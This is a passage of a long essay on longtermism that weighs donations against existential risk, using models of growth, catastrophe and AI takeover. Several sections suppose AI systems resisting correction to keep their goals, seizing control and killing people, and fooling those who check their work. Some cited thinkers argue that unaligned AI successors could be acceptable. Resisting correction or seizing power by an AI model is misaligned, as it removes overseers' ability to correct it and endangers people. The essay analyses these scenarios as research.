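A project that yields a benefit b in every century that people survive is worth 4b under a constant 20% risk. If the danger ends after this century, the project is worth 0.8 × 1,000b = 800b, which is 200 times as much. The value of the AI research also rises 200-fold, from 0.1v to 20v.

The factors match because both options depend on the same later centuries. K is the expected number of centuries, counting this one, that a civilisation has if it survives this one. K is 5 if the danger never ends and 1,000 if it ends now. The research is worth frKv and the project is worth (1 − r)Kb. Dividing one by the other removes K, so the choice between them depends on f, b, v and this century's risk, r, not on the length of the future. A sceptic who counts a vast future in favour of the research has to count it in favour of the project too.

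A higher risk still favours the sceptic in one way, because the ratio contains r/(1 − r), the odds of catastrophe this century. These odds are 0.25 at a 20% risk and 1 at a 50% risk. If f stays the same, raising the risk from 20% to 50% therefore quadruples the value of the research relative to that of the project.

The seeds fit this model less well, because they provide a benefit only once, in 2526. Their expected benefit is 328 lives under a constant 20% risk per century and 797 if the danger ends after this century. A time of perils makes the seeds much more valuable, but it raises the value of AI research far more, since the research could preserve every century after 2526 as well.

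### Will the danger end?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who instead expects a large fall, such as a 200-fold drop from 20% a century to 0.1%, needs to explain why.

Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the phrase "time of perils", hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its inventions. Ord develops this into a list of civilisational virtues, including patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the idea lacks detail and tests some of the virtues. Suppose every country cared about all of humanity, not only its own citizens. A country with 5% of the world's population would then have 20 times as many people to protect, so reducing existential risk would become at most 20 times more important to it.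 For India and China, with more than 15% each, the factor would be less than seven. Governments could also become more patient, but voters would probably remove a government much more patient than themselves.

Space settlement is another popular answer. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over a century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth. Distances of several light years might protect people better, but settling other stars would take millennia, and at a 20% risk per century people would almost certainly not survive that long.

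These are good objections to particular explanations, but they leave open a reply about the starting point. Humans have existed for some 300,000 years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. Given that history, the claim that the risk is now 20% a century is surprising. Someone who accepts such a sudden rise has no obvious reason to find a later fall much stranger than a permanently high level. The sceptic could answer that big changes in risk seem rare, which is a reason to expect present conditions to last, or that risk might fall for a while and then rise again with each new weapon.

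Uncertainty about future risk helps the longtermist, but perhaps less than one might expect. With a 1% credence that the danger ends this century and a 99% credence that it never does, the 10% cut is worth 0.3v. With a 10% credence that it ends this century, the cut is worth 2.1v. A small credence gives an astronomical value only if one also assumes that the later risk could be far below 0.1%, or that later centuries will be far better than this one. Weitzman's averages were so fragile because they depended on the most optimistic case in the same way. These assumptions also raise the value of a lasting project by the same factor.

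### Could superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad deliberately leaves out what may be the best argument for a time of perils, which is that AI itself would end it. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that superintelligence might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. A superintelligence that shared people's aims could watch for engineered diseases, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and use its head start to stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. It could also copy itself exactly, so its policies might last far longer than any human institution's. On this view, the transition to superintelligence is a one-time risk, and if it goes well, there may never be another as great.

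Many people who fear AI also describe it as a one-off threat, with lasting safety to follow if it is successfully controlled. This is awkward for the sceptic, because the projects they want to abandon would then have a long future in which to produce benefits. If AI is instead the first of many such threats, the research would delay catastrophe only briefly.

The argument needs the AI system to keep acting in humanity's interest for a very long time. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) doubt that good initial aims would be enough to ensure this. People may learn later that they specified the aims badly, or the system may change its aims as it rewrites itself. Corrigibility, meaning that the system accepts correction, would protect against this. However, Growiec and Prettner expect most systems to resist correction, because changing their goals would make it harder to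 achieve the ones they already have.

They put this into a formula. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions (which in their usage includes people handing them over willingly), p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that a system with good goals can't be corrected later. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

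p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of these four probabilities is 50%, the total is about 19%, and a third of it comes from systems that began with good goals. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately. But if roughly a third of the danger comes after the handover, the time of perils wouldn't end when superintelligence arrived. A single authority strong enough to prevent every later catastrophe could also make its own mistakes permanent, which would be another kind of existential catastrophe.

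### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Even people who accept longtermist ethics can overstate what reducing risk would achieve. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) starts with a calculation by Bostrom. If Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, so cutting existential risk by even a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives.

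Thorstad replies that Bostrom's figure refers to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that pessimists assume. The objection is decisive if risk recurs. But if nearly all the danger falls in the transition, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point raises the chance of humanity lasting the billion years by about that much, and Bostrom's arithmetic is roughly right.

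The second mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that success would save ten billion people for a million years. With one of their three estimates of the biological risk, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds other risks, for a total of 20% a century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because something else would probably kill the people the programme saved. If the programme reduces risk for only one century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100. Even with the highest of the three estimates of biological risk, the programme would still cost $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved.

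The third mistake Thorstad identifies is that calculations like these tend to assume the population will stay in the billions for as long as Earth can support it. Demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. Digital minds, if they count morally, could make the population far larger.

The donor's choice shows how much these corrections matter. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that $250 billion buys a 1% cut in risk, so $1 million buys a cut of one part in 25 million. Suppose that AI research is equally effective, that AI accounts for all of a 20% risk this century, and that a century contains ten billion lives. Saving a life from malaria costs about $5,000. The table gives the expected number of lives saved for $1 million, with an imaginary project that saves 1,000 lives in every century for comparison.

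| Use of $1 million | 20% risk in every century | 20% this century, then 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets now | 200 | 200 |
| Seeds for 2526 | 328 | 797 |
| AI research | 400 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 lives in every century | 4,000 | 800,000 |

With a constant risk, the first three projects are so close that the choice between them depends on the guess about effectiveness. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made that guess for a different field, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. With a time of perils, the research could be 100 times less effective and still match the seeds. If later centuries held one billion people instead of ten billion, the research's figure of 80,000 would fall to about 8,000. The imaginary project does ten times as well as the research in both columns, so it matters a lot whether the donor could buy anything with an effect that lasts as well ("Which projects keep their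 effect once superintelligence arrives").

### How much the assumptions matter

A model that counts time in centuries is too coarse for a danger that might arrive in 2030. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years and lets both the risk and the value of each year follow any path. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk is 0.22% a year for the first century (about 20% in total) and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

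A more realistic action might reduce the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. If risk and value both stay constant, that is worth 0.0005 of a year, or about four hours. If the danger is temporary (a "time of perils"), it is worth about three days. If the value of the future also grows with the cube of time, it is worth about 55,000 years, roughly 100 million times as much as in the first case. Growth and safety reinforce each other, since a time of perils multiplies the gain by 18 when value is constant and by about 160,000 when it grows cubically.

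Muñoz Morán also considers a second period of high risk, separated from the first by a calmer era. The second period reduces the gain from reducing risk by only about a fifth at the settings used, so the hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly right. But two dangerous periods followed by a long safe future are very different from a danger that returns every century. When value is constant, the gain is hardly larger under a gradually declining risk than under a constant one.

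The value of an action also depends on how long it reduces risk, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. In a time of perils with constant value, extending the effect from five years to 50 makes the action ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 only a little more than doubles the action's value. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else would often have done the same thing later.

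### Growing out of the danger

Economists have a different explanation for why risk might fall, which is that people get rich enough to pay for safety. In his 2020 model, Leopold Aschenbrenner divides the economy into one sector that produces consumption C and another that produces safety H. The hazard rate is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ sets the overall level of danger, ε is how strongly consumption raises it and β is how strongly safety lowers it. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption and safety together leaves the hazard unchanged, so safety has to grow faster. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their welfare and their lives become more worth protecting, so a sensible planner moves workers into safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls towards zero, following what economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*,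 concludes that even a short period of stagnation could substantially reduce humanity's long-run prospects. He also finds that catastrophe may be unavoidable if consumption raises the danger steeply and returns to research diminish fast.

The later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), adds a simpler reason for faster growth. Suppose an era's technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year until people invent something safer. The total risk is 9.5% if that takes 100 years and 4.9% if it takes 50. According to the December 2025 abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Earlier models made stagnation look safe by assuming that it carried no risk.

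Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it fits the main dangers. Misaligned AI and engineered diseases come from technology, not consumption, and safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. The optimistic result assumes that somebody allocates resources well, but each country would prefer the others to pay for safety. Commenters in a 2019 online discussion of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, add that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of their rivals, however rich they are.

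The argument about speed is especially hard to apply to AI. If the danger comes from building superintelligence, and not from the years spent at some level of technology, going faster may only bring the same risk forward. A commenter in the same discussion makes this point using Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where black balls are catastrophic inventions. Drawing faster doesn't change how many balls are black. Faster progress could even make things worse if safety research needs time more than money. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that a few years' head start for safety technology could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

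### How much risk is growth worth?

The other economic models treat AI as both the danger and the source of growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should use such a technology and when it should stop. In the simple version that Stanford GSB describes, AI makes the economy grow very fast but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is η in the Ramsey rule. For a rough calculation, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people start with a yearly welfare of 6. If η is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each year of AI adds 0.1 to welfare. The expected loss from extinction is 1% of welfare, or 0.06 at first. People should continue until welfare reaches 10, where the gain and the loss are equal. By then, 40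 years have passed, consumption has grown 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If η is 2, each further increase in consumption adds so little that welfare can never rise above 7. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Jones finds the same contrast. In the models, a society with logarithmic welfare accepts gambles with a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a society with η of 2 or more is very cautious, even if AI could make growth explode. The length of the future has no effect on the rough calculation, because it multiplies the welfare people would gain and the welfare they would lose by the same factor. Jones's society is deciding how much danger to accept for its own enrichment, so a longtermist can't infer from its answer how valuable the far future is.

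Growiec and Prettner extend this approach to dangers that appear after AI has taken charge. They compare an economy under human control, growing at 1.75% a year, with a fully automated one, which they expect to grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. They test values of η from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. With η above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to remove the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if some of the risk can't be removed. With η at 1 or below, the planner may accept the gamble but would still pay a large amount to make it safer. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

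Their best scenario assumes that people never go extinct once a well-meaning and correctable AI system is in charge, which is an extreme version of the time of perils. But their conclusion hardly depends on that assumption. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a constant benefit that lasts for ever is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years of it. Adding Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year reduces that to about 48. Thorstad's objections have little force here because the argument gives so little weight to later centuries. A sceptic could therefore appeal to people alive now and their near descendants to recommend AI research, without settling whether the danger will ever end ("Reasons to plan that do not depend on the size of the future"). At a 2% discount rate, though, a life saved by the seeds in 2526 would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life saved today.

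## What an AI takeover would leave of the future

The models in the last section treated a catastrophe as the end of everything valuable. An AI takeover doesn't fit that description well, because AI systems would still be running the world afterwards and there might still be people. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that a distant-future project brings benefits only if human civilisation lasts. Whether this is true depends on who would be alive after a takeover and what the future would then be worth.

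### Who would still be alive

Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026) started an argument about longtermists' priorities. Hutchinson, a longtermist herself, had noticed that other longtermists now worried less about extinction and more about a few people using AI to seize extreme power. Some of the change made sense to her, because language models understand human wishes much better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes an AI system with wholly alien goals seem less likely. But she was still puzzled, since extinction is obviously permanent, whereas the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade.

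William MacAskill replied that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, the human species continues, and in essentially all of them AI still spreads to the stars. He therefore thought extinction was the wrong thing to have in mind, and wrote that "AI safety is about who we want to guide the future". He put the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance that one meaningfully changes the long-term value of whatever civilisation comes from Earth at more than 50%. When a reader asked about the survival of the human species, he said that after disempowerment it was more likely than not to last beyond 2100, and that he might put the chance at 80% or more.

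His main reason is that keeping people alive takes very few resources. He estimates that present-day civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system. A rough check on energy supports him, since people use about 20 trillion watts, or one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. Crops need sunlight as well, but all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about one part in two billion of that output. So a few AI systems that cared very slightly about keeping some humans would be enough for some to survive. These systems might feel some concern or nostalgia, want to keep promises made to human allies, or want people for experiments.

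Other forum members disagreed. Tristan Katz thought there were quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. Linch, who mostly agreed with MacAskill, expected either under 5% or over 95% of people to die. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason for killing people that is unrelated to sunlight. Survivors might try to build a rival superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them all for ever. According to one reply to that essay, a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but the chance is nearer to 50% than 99%.

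MacAskill's 80% also covers more than AI takeovers, since he thinks that in most cases of disempowerment people would generally feel fine about it. Humans will probably survive if they gladly hand over control, but the sceptic is worried about takeovers, and the figure might be lower for takeovers alone.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks a hostile takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. His estimate excludes cases where AI systems gain power through deals with humans that the systems largely honour.

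In Greenblatt's estimate, most of the danger comes from industrial growth. AI systems with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would probably kill everyone as a side effect of that growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use. Greenblatt sees an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to spare people. He also sees a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the systems are impatient, because rivals are racing one another, or because sparing people is such a low priority that it never gets done.

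Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%. Greenblatt raises this to 75% because the systems might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand fast. That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AI systems that want people dead and 5% for the takeover itself, since mass killing could make it easier to win. In takeovers that fall short of extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Linch finds a 35% death rate implausible, but an average of 35% could easily come from a mixture of takeovers that kill almost nobody and others that kill almost everybody.

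A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that the AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that they had picked up the right preferences in training at only 1%. To spare actual people, a system must care about them and not about a substitute that is easier to provide, such as simulated humans who constantly praise it. Developers who could instil that much concern would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good objection to relying on the AI systems' kindness. It has less force against the motives on MacAskill's list that require no kindness, such as wanting people for experiments, though survival on those terms would be an unappealing prospect.

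### What survival would mean for the seeds

Greenblatt doesn't think these disagreements should change what most people do. He is probably right about people trying to prevent a takeover, since a takeover would be terrible either way. For the donor's seed store, the disagreement matters more as the chance of a takeover rises. If we ignore all other dangers and assume that any survivors could still farm, a 20% chance of a takeover leaves the seeds with 96% of their value when people survive in 80% of takeovers, and about 83% when they survive in only 12.5%. If the chance of a takeover is 90%, those figures fall to 82% and 21%.

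The survivors may not be able to farm, though. Greenblatt points out that AI systems with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks that preserving the Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the available resources, but that keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. If half of the surviving populations had no farmland, the 82% would fall to 46%.

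The estimates also cover too short a period for the donor, whose seeds are meant for 2526. MacAskill's covers survival past 2100. Greenblatt counts human extinction as caused by AI only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, which would mean by 2360 if the takeover came in 2060.

### Could the future stop altogether?

MacAskill's figure of under 1% is correct only if AI systems that take over would almost always go on to spread through space, and if another intelligent species would usually evolve after people died out with no AI successor.

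An AI that destroyed humanity might not go on to create a spacefaring civilisation. Maxime Riché, who has written a series of essays on what alien civilisations mean for longtermism, points out that destroying humanity takes less ability than also surviving without it. An AI system could, for example, release a plague while it still depends on people to run its power stations. Developers may also train systems not to value their own survival or long-term influence, and such a system might take over without caring what came next. Riché gives a misaligned AI only a 50% chance of creating a spacefaring civilisation. He assumed that figure for a simple model, but it is far below "essentially all". If AI systems have a 10% chance of taking over this century and half of those that do then fail to create such a civilisation, the chance of that outcome is 5%, not counting any civilisation that might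 evolve later.

The future could also end in a catastrophe that doesn't involve an AI successor. Toby Ord's estimates put the existential risk from everything except AI at roughly 7% this century, and only part of that is extinction. Even if all of it were, MacAskill's figure could still hold if another species reached the stars at least 85% of the time and AI systems never failed.

One reader asked MacAskill whether he had allowed for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Plants and animals might have no defence against mirror bacteria, which makes them a worse problem for MacAskill than an ordinary plague, since they could also kill off the species that might otherwise replace humans. The reader added that people have another 75 years to invent new ways of destroying the world. The "under 1%" estimate therefore looks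 overconfident, but a takeover is still much more likely to change who directs the future than to leave nobody directing it.

### Would anything in it matter?

An AI civilisation that spread through space would be no comfort to a longtermist if nothing in it had any value. MacAskill does not seem to think that spreading is enough, since *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives both misaligned AI takeover and extinction as examples of a "roughly zero-value" future.

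Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for something close to that in *Losing the Future*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a future in which machines enclose every star within ten thousand light years to collect its energy, but nobody feels any happiness about it. They argue that a feature of minds will exist in the distant future mainly if something wants it there. Humans would presumably choose a future with consciousness, happiness and people who care about one another. A superintelligence with other goals would keep these only if they were useful, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess that they wouldn't be. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion without feeling anything, and it wouldn't have played better if its designers had given it pleasure and pain.

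They know of nothing in gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI model's internal numbers during training, that would tend to produce a mind that cares or one that wants more consciousness in the world. A system that started out conscious might even remove its consciousness if being conscious got in the way. They present this as a guess. They put the chance that superintelligence cares about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences even lower.

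Yudkowsky and Soares would call it a tragedy if AI systems filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, even if every copy felt as much pleasure as possible forever. A hedonistic total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of pleasure, might call the same future close to perfect.

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an AI system that doesn't do what people want could still be good to leave in charge. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes his essay as considering whether such a system could have moral value by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano distinguishes between whether an AI system deserves moral concern because it can suffer and whether satisfying its preferences would be good. The second question matters more for the far future, since a system that can suffer could still use a galaxy's resources for something worthless.

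Christiano thought that people who want to be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those AIs do, are wrongly comparing them to children. He suggested it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange version of profit. Such a future might have moral value, but that isn't obvious.

Christiano was more hopeful about a system that came from something like a simulated civilisation, which had evolved and faced the same choice about its own successors. People wouldn't know exactly what such beings valued, but if civilisations in general were willing to hand over to others in the same position, each might gain as often as it lost. One reader objected that anyone who would hand the universe to such beings rather than run a 10% risk of extinction must expect them to be fairly friendly, which would make them aligned. The disagreement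 is partly about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses only for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that had decent values but wasn't trying to do that would count as unaligned.

### The case that it could be worth a lot

Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual case for alarm about AI, thinks total utilitarians have little reason to prefer aligned AI to unaligned AI. Utilitarians judge a future by whether the beings in it are conscious (or, on another version of the theory, have preferences) and whether their lives go well, and they give human preferences no special weight.

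He doubts that unaligned AI would lack consciousness. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many theories attribute it to how a mind processes information, which a machine could do too. This is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, since consciousness evolved without anyone wanting it. They can answer that evolution had to work with nerve cells and small changes, while a superintelligence could redesign its mind from scratch. Nobody knows whether an efficient mind has to be conscious.

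Barnett also doubts that humans would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, the most common reason people deliberately create conscious beings is to raise animals for food. If humans keep control of AI, he expects them to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AI systems would probably share many human ideas about what is valuable, because they would have learned from vast amounts of human writing. There might also be far more of them than there would be humans. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment research is unclear and plausibly about zero.

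Greenblatt replied that this misses the most important considerations. He argued that nearly all the value in a very large future would probably come from somebody deliberately trying to create it. An AI system's enjoyment of its work would be a by-product, and might produce very little value for the energy used compared with a mind designed to have a wonderful life. So it hardly matters if most humans spend their wealth on themselves, provided that some spend it well. He expects thoughtful humans to end up agreeing with him more often than AI systems would, since training is likely to leave the systems with odd, specific goals.

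Another reader supported Greenblatt with a toy model. It assumes there are a million possible sets of values, and that humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If each of those gets an equal share of the future, yours gets a thousandth. If an unaligned AI instead holds a thousand sets chosen at random, yours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so its expected share is a millionth.

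The result depends almost entirely on the AI's values being chosen at random. If the AI instead copied half of its thousand values from humanity's, yours would have an even chance of being included, and its expected share would be one in 2,000, half of what it gets under human control. Much of the argument between Barnett and his critics is therefore about where AI systems get their goals. Barnett has a point if the goals come mostly from human writing, but Greenblatt's view seems more likely if they come mostly from later training that rewards success at tasks, including fooling the people who check the work.

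Barnett and Greenblatt had already quantified the disagreement in a discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). Each percentage below is a share of the value of that person's preferred future. Greenblatt preferred human control, and Barnett preferred aligned AI built straight away.

| Future | Greenblatt | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, built now | – | 100% |
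| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | – | 50% |
| Unaligned AI, built now | 10–30% (if it takes over) | 15% |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | – | 25% |
| Aliens | 50–90% | – |

Barnett puts the value of unaligned AI at only 15%, well within Greenblatt's range, and Greenblatt said that they perhaps disagreed only slightly about the numbers. But Barnett said that he cares about the people alive now, their relationships and their present values, so his estimates aren't those of a strict utilitarian. He expects much of this to be gone in 100 years however well AI turns out, which is why he thinks waiting a century for aligned AI would lose half of the value. He also said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

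Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about how much risk reduction would justify delaying AI. On Barnett's figures, waiting a century to eliminate the risk of misalignment would be worthwhile only if the risk from building AI now were above 59%. Greenblatt thinks a longtermist should keep waiting as long as another year cuts the risk of disaster by at least 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

Greenblatt also rates AI systems that take over well below aliens. Barnett called this a "pretty bizarre view", since AI companies train their systems on human data and aliens have never met us. Greenblatt answered that he meant only AI systems that had seized control, and that a takeover is strong evidence that their makers failed to give them good values. He added that aliens are in much the same position as humans, so it seems fair to treat their claim on the future as similar to ours. He would also be fairly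 happy with dogs if somebody carefully made them as intelligent as people. Barnett didn't accept that a takeover is such strong evidence, because humans also lie about what they would do with power.

The choice of moral theory can matter more than any of these facts about AI. Barnett compares a total utilitarian with someone who wants the human species to continue and someone who cares only about people living now or soon. The last two have reason to want aligned AI, because a takeover might kill everybody they care about, and a large and happy civilisation of machines wouldn't make up for that for them.

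### Welcoming a successor

Some people would go further than Barnett and welcome replacement. One reader of his essay names the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the economist Robin Hanson and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach as thinkers who seem to give the human species no special weight. Another forum member, Dave Cortright, asked Hutchinson what makes humans so precious. If Neanderthals or *T. rex* had declared themselves the pinnacle of evolution and prevented anything from succeeding them, he said, we wouldn't be here. He didn't want humans to die out, but he thought it speciesist to stop natural selection at us. This is a weak argument for accepting replacement, because the Neanderthals could have had reason to object even though later species turned out well by their own standards, and natural selection doesn't favour good successors over bad ones.

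A better argument from Barnett is that humans will be replaced anyway. Everyone alive today will die and leave the world to people with different values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. If that kind of change is acceptable, he asks, why is it so terrible for AI systems to inherit the world? In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he also describes how this could happen peacefully. Unaligned AI systems would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with humans, and people could be better off as a result.

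The comparison with children has limits. A new generation grows up among the old one, with the same kind of body and much of the same culture, so its values are likely to be closer to its parents' than an AI system's would be. Parents also expect to die of old age rather than be killed by their children. This second difference would disappear if the AI systems stayed within the law and people survived, but that would hardly be the kind of takeover that worries the sceptic.

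A successor that people choose is easier to defend than one that takes over. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. The essay argues that this would be much better than fixing today's values in place, but that the systems should first be aligned, coherent and well tested. That condition is a reason to continue the alignment research that an indifferent utilitarian might give up.

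The value of an AI-run future therefore affects the donor's other option, AI research, more than it affects the seeds. In the last section's example, which counted a takeover as a total loss, $1 million of research on controlling AI saved an expected 80,000 lives if the danger ends after this century. If an AI-run future is worth 10–30% of a human one, as Greenblatt thinks, that falls to between 56,000 and 72,000, and the research still looks far better than the seeds. If it is worth as much as a human one, preventing a takeover gains nothing in later centuries. The research then benefits only people living this century, saving about 80 lives at most, while bed nets would save 200. A utilitarian who doesn't mind AI replacing humanity thus has a good reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that the money would do more good elsewhere, at least if "elsewhere" means AI research.

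### Another species on Earth

If humans die out and no AI system takes their place (outcome E), something else might eventually build a civilisation. MacAskill thinks life capable of technology would probably evolve again while the Earth remains habitable.

There is plenty of time for another technological species to evolve. It took about 66 million years to get from the extinction of the dinosaurs to spacecraft, and if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that leaves about 15 times as long. Animals have existed for some 600 million years and have produced one technological species. If such species arise at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one more is about 81% in a billion years and about 57% in 500 million.

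Intelligent life evolved once on Earth, but this is very weak evidence that it would evolve again if humans died out. Only a planet that has produced an intelligent species has anyone on it to estimate the odds, so we would find one success in our own past even if the odds against it were enormous. The chance of a second success also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A disease that killed only humans would leave apes, crows and octopuses behind, while a catastrophe that destroyed most complex life might set evolution back by hundreds of millions of years.

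Nobody knows how good a re-evolved civilisation would be. It should score fairly high by Greenblatt's reasoning about aliens and dogs, since its members would have evolved on the same planet and faced similar problems. But this doesn't help the donor, because seeds stored for 500 years would have been dead for millions of years by the time anyone could plant them.

### If aliens would use the stars anyway

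Riché takes the idea of other successors furthest. He proposes that very little would be lost if humanity never created a spacefaring civilisation, because others would create much the same value. He calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which combines two other hypotheses.

The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that if humans never settle the galaxies within their reach, other civilisations will eventually settle most of them. Riché's best guess is that they would recover at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that these civilisations would do about as much good with each star as humans would. He guesses 95–99% as much, but uses 90% to be slightly cautious. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.90 gives about 0.75. On these estimates, humanity's disappearance would remove only about a quarter of the value people usually attach to its future, so preventing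 extinction would be worth about 75% less than they usually assume.

The 84% figure relies on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory that recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. In a large enough universe there may be exact copies of humanity, whose choices always match ours, and Riché counts the effects of their choices along with ours. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, civilisations are rare, and there is one copy of humanity and nobody to use what it leaves. In the other, civilisations are common, and there are 100 copies with neighbours who would take over 90% of what each one left. Assume every copy would otherwise have settled the same amount of space. If we consider only one humanity, we expect neighbours to recover 45% of its resources. Counting all the copies raises this to 89%, because most of them are in the crowded universe.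 A person who rejects this way of counting has much less reason to believe that others would use our galaxies if we didn't.

The similarity hypothesis depends heavily on ignorance. Riché argues that the value of any civilisation over such long periods is so uncertain that the expected differences between civilisations shrink. This argument is reasonable but limited, because we know more about humans than about aliens. Anyone who cares about something unusual, for example, knows from their own case that at least one human does. Greenblatt's range for aliens, 50–90%, allows for the possibility that some of them are cruel or lack empathy. Most of that range is well below Riché's figure, which he calls speculative.

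If he is roughly right, an AI takeover could be worse than human extinction alone. He assumes for simplicity that misaligned AI creates no value. If a misaligned AI dies soon after killing everybody, it leaves resources in space that aliens might use well, but if it spreads, it takes those resources. A spreading AI is also worse under Greenblatt's less extreme values. If an alien future is worth 70% as much as a human one and aliens recover 84% of the resources, extinction leaves 59% of the value, while a spreading AI whose future is worth 20% leaves about 20% in the same region. If the reachable universe has no aliens, extinction is worse, because even an AI civilisation of fairly low value is better than none. Some proposals for influencing what a misaligned AI would do are based on this possibility ("Work meant for a future that humans do not direct").

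Nobody has detected an alien civilisation, so all of these figures come from theory. Riché's argument applies only to people who care about the total value in the universe, wherever it is and whoever enjoys it. Even if aliens settle our galaxy in a hundred million years and live very good lives, they will arrive too late to help people facing famine in 2526.

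## Which projects keep their effect once superintelligence arrives

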